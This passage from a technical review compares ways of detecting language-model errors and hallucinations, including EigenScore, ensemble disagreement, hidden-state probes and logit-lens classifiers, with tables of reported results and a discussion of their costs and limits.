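|---|---|---|---|
| Name a river in Europe | Rhine, Danube, Seine and others | wide | 0 |
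| When was a little-known painter born? | ten different years | wide | at least 9 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney, ten times | none | 10 |

EigenScore, effective rank and semantic entropy would all flag the first question and miss the third. Most questions in the datasets above ask for one particular fact, so the datasets contain few questions of the first kind and hardly test this weakness.

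Wang and colleagues argue that aleatoric uncertainty hides epistemic uncertainty within a single answer and that sampling makes the epistemic part visible. They split the variance of a hidden state h into two terms, where θ stands for the model's weights:

variance of h = average over θ of the variance given θ + variance over θ of the average given θ

The second term measures epistemic uncertainty. When we sample ten answers from one model, the parameters θ stay fixed, so by this definition the spread of the answers belongs entirely to the first term. Sampling can still detect ignorance, because a model that lacks a fact often spreads its probability over several guesses, but sampling can't distinguish these guesses from valid alternative answers.

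EigenScore also cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can hallucinate with low uncertainty when its knowledge is wrong or outdated. Single-letter answers cause a similar problem, which is why EigenScore did no better than chance when Liang and colleagues tested it on MMLU.

Chen and colleagues suspected that extreme values in the second-to-last layer make a model overconfident. To reduce repeated errors, they clipped the top and bottom 0.2% of each coordinate's recent values while the model generated its answers. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 points. AUROC covers all errors together, so the gain doesn't show how many confident errors the clipping exposed.

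### Disagreement between separately trained models

Comparing several separately trained models can help distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. If they all give many rivers similar probabilities, the question probably has many answers. If each is confident of a different birth year, at least some are wrong.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure this disagreement with a "geometric spread", named after the geometric mean of the models' probabilities. It doesn't use hidden states or angles. For S models with next-token probabilities q₁ to q_S, they multiply the probabilities the models give each token, take the S-th root, and add up the results over the vocabulary to get Z. The spread is −ln(Z), which equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from the pooled prediction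 to each model's own. The corrected spread multiplies this by S/(S − 1) to allow for the small number of models.

| First model | Second model | Entropy of the first model | Corrected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Entropy is highest in the first row, where the models assign both tokens equal probability. The spread is positive only in the second row, where the models' predictions contradict each other. Comparing output probabilities also avoids a problem that angles have because separately trained models can store the same information along different directions.

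Ravanbakhsh and colleagues asked which signal best predicts a model's reducible loss in a given context, meaning the part of its expected surprisal that a better model could remove. They didn't know the true next-token probabilities, so they substituted a much stronger model's predictions and measured the KL divergence from these to the smaller models' predictions. They compared the corrected spread with the entropy of one model and with a linear probe on one model's hidden state. The table gives R², the share of variation between contexts that each signal explains, at the largest size tested in each public model family.

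| Models compared | Stronger model | Spread | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Pythia models, 410M | MPT-30B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Three DataDecide models, 598M | OLMo-7B | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 14B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Three Delphi models, 9.7B | Delphi 25B | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

Spread did better than entropy at the larger sizes of these four families. In a fifth family of small models that predict single characters, with 0.9 to 51 million parameters, entropy did better at every size.

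Spread has a built-in advantage in this test because it is also part of the target. The reducible loss, averaged over the models, equals their uncorrected spread plus the divergence between the stronger model and the pooled prediction. The probe was at a disadvantage because it had to learn thousands of weights from 1,152 contexts. Its negative R² means that it did worse than guessing the average every time, but with so little training data, this doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information.

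Disagreement can't reveal errors that all the models share, as in the last row of the example. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues project that if the measured trends continue to a trillion parameters, spread would account for only 13% to 33% of the reducible loss, depending on the model family. These are long extrapolations that also depend on an estimate of how unpredictable text is.

Ensembles that take less compute to train show less disagreement among their models. Training one model halfway and then continuing it in several different ways loses about 63% of the spread between fully separate models, according to a fitted formula. Most users have only one version of a model, so a method that needs two or three separate training runs is mainly an option for developers.

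### Hidden states before a confident error

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model writes anything, to predict whether it would answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. The main question set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions, some about events after the model's training data ends and others about obscure earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars.

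Token probabilities did little to distinguish right answers from other responses. Qwen3-1.7B gave its chosen tokens an average probability of about 0.90 in right answers and 0.86 in all other responses, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Its five most confident wrong answers averaged about 0.95. Refusals also had high probabilities, because the model nearly always begins them with the same words.

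A probe can appear to detect errors when it only detects hard questions. For example, a question that mentions 2025 probably concerns an event absent from the model's training data. Kazei therefore compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, year and subject. The table gives the probe's lead over that classifier in percentage points of accuracy.

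| Model | Refusal or wrong answer, ConfabQA | Right or not, PopQA | Right or not, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Gemma 2 2B led by 16.3 points in the first test. Llama's lead of 2.2 points is within the variation between test folds. In Qwen and Gemma, then, the hidden state shows whether the model is about to refuse or to give a wrong answer. It is much less useful for predicting whether Qwen's answer will be right. On ConfabQA, Qwen's correctness probe led by only 2.4 points, and it trailed by 2.5 on obscure questions.

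Llama is the exception, and refusals don't fully explain its result. When Kazei removed them, the lead was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since the lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei thinks this training is the most likely cause. Testing this would require training the same model with and without that stage.

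Clusters were a poor guide to correctness in Qwen because a tight cluster can consist of errors. In the model's last layer, refusals formed a separate group along the directions of greatest variance, and so did some of the confident wrong answers.

The angles between directions could also mislead. Kazei found a "refusal direction" in three ways: from the probe, from a dictionary of features that another network had learned, and by directly searching for the vector that best produced a refusal's opening words. These directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but adding any of them to the hidden state had nearly the same effect. Adding the probe's direction at 0.9 times the state's typical length made 97% of 30 formerly wrong answers begin like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals. Pushing the state the opposite way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of right answers right.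 The direction controls how the response begins and has little influence on whether the model can recall the fact.

The ConfabQA figures may be unreliable because nobody systematically checked the reference answers and Qwen3-1.7B judged its own responses. The probes still led when a stricter model that could search the web supplied the labels.

### Classifiers that use the whole network

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models had answered correctly. One classifier used the hidden state of the first answer token. Another used entropy and the chosen token's rank and surprisal, all computed at every layer with the logit lens. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models for each classifier and for the confidence the models stated when asked.

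| Signal | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens features from all layers | 75–85% | 71–94% |
| Hidden state, best layer | 62–77% | 58–74% |
| Stated confidence in the answer | 51–78% | 50–63% |

The logit-lens classifier used features from every layer and token position, while the hidden-state classifier used one vector, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden states contain less information. The paper's headline accuracy of about 75% should also be compared with a baseline. Gemma 2 9B answered so many TriviaQA questions correctly that always predicting "right" was 73.5% accurate, and the hidden-state classifier reached 78.5%.

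Final-layer entropy and surprisal were the most important features on TriviaQA, so ordinary output confidence accounts for much of the result. But in all six models, classifiers using only the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than those using only the final layer. This is some of the best evidence here that a model's internals contain information about errors that its final output probabilities don't. However, the earlier layers also supplied far more features, and the features were token probabilities, not angles.

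Liu and colleagues used a cosine to detect misleading passages. They took the cosine between each answer token's final hidden state and the average embedding of the passage tokens that received the most attention. They then subtracted a measure of how much the feed-forward networks changed the prediction. On average across four models, the combined score was higher with a correct passage than with a falsified one for 79% of questions. The models' stated confidence was higher with the correct passage for only 20%. The researchers didn't separate the cosine's contribution from that of the other measure. The test also requires two passages for the same question.

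### Choosing between label-free scores and trained probes

These methods differ in what they require as much as in how well they work.

| Method | Labelled answers | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy or surprisal | none | almost none | token probabilities |
| Discrete semantic entropy | none | ten answers and a second model | text only |
| EigenScore or effective rank | none | ten answers | hidden states |
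| Trained probe | hundreds or thousands | training, then almost nothing | hidden states |
| Ensemble spread | none | two or more trained models | token probabilities |

Users of a model available only through an online service usually can't see its hidden states, so they can't use EigenScore or probes. With open weights, a probe takes much less computation per question because it needs only one pass through the model. Kazei's probes run before the model generates an answer.

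A probe can be slightly more accurate than EigenScore on the task the probe was trained for. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chen and colleagues report 81.3% accuracy for EigenScore with 50 example prompts. They quote 83.3% for a method that trained 1,024 classifiers on the same dataset. In practice, EigenScore also needs some labelled answers to set the threshold above which an answer counts as wrong.

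Probes may fail on new tasks. Kazei trained correctness probes on one question set and applied them to another. The Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, but the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse than that baseline on average. Label-free scores have no training set to overfit, but they can fail too, as EigenScore did on MMLU and Chain-of-Embedding did when its sign reversed between models.

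Most of these studies compare a new score with entropy but don't combine the two. A score that performs worse than entropy could still detect errors that entropy misses, and two scores with the same AUROC may or may not detect the same errors. A direct test would predict correctness from entropy and answer length, then add the angle score and see whether predictions on new questions improve. *LLM Microscope*'s comparison of early and final layers comes closest to this test. The studies of sampled answers divide surprisal by the number of tokens, which only partly controls for length. Kazei's baselines account for the words and length of the question but not for how common the answer's tokens are, and none of the main experiments in the other four studies holds token frequency fixed.

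Researchers have studied calibration less than ranking. Liu and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence was systematically too high, but they report only accuracy and AUROC for their own classifiers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that adjusting the next-token probabilities of 45 public checkpoints reduced their loss by less than 0.34%, so those probabilities were already close to calibrated. That result applies to token probabilities, not to the spread. An EigenScore of −0.8 can't be read as a probability until it is fitted to labelled answers, and the fit may not hold for another model or kind of question.
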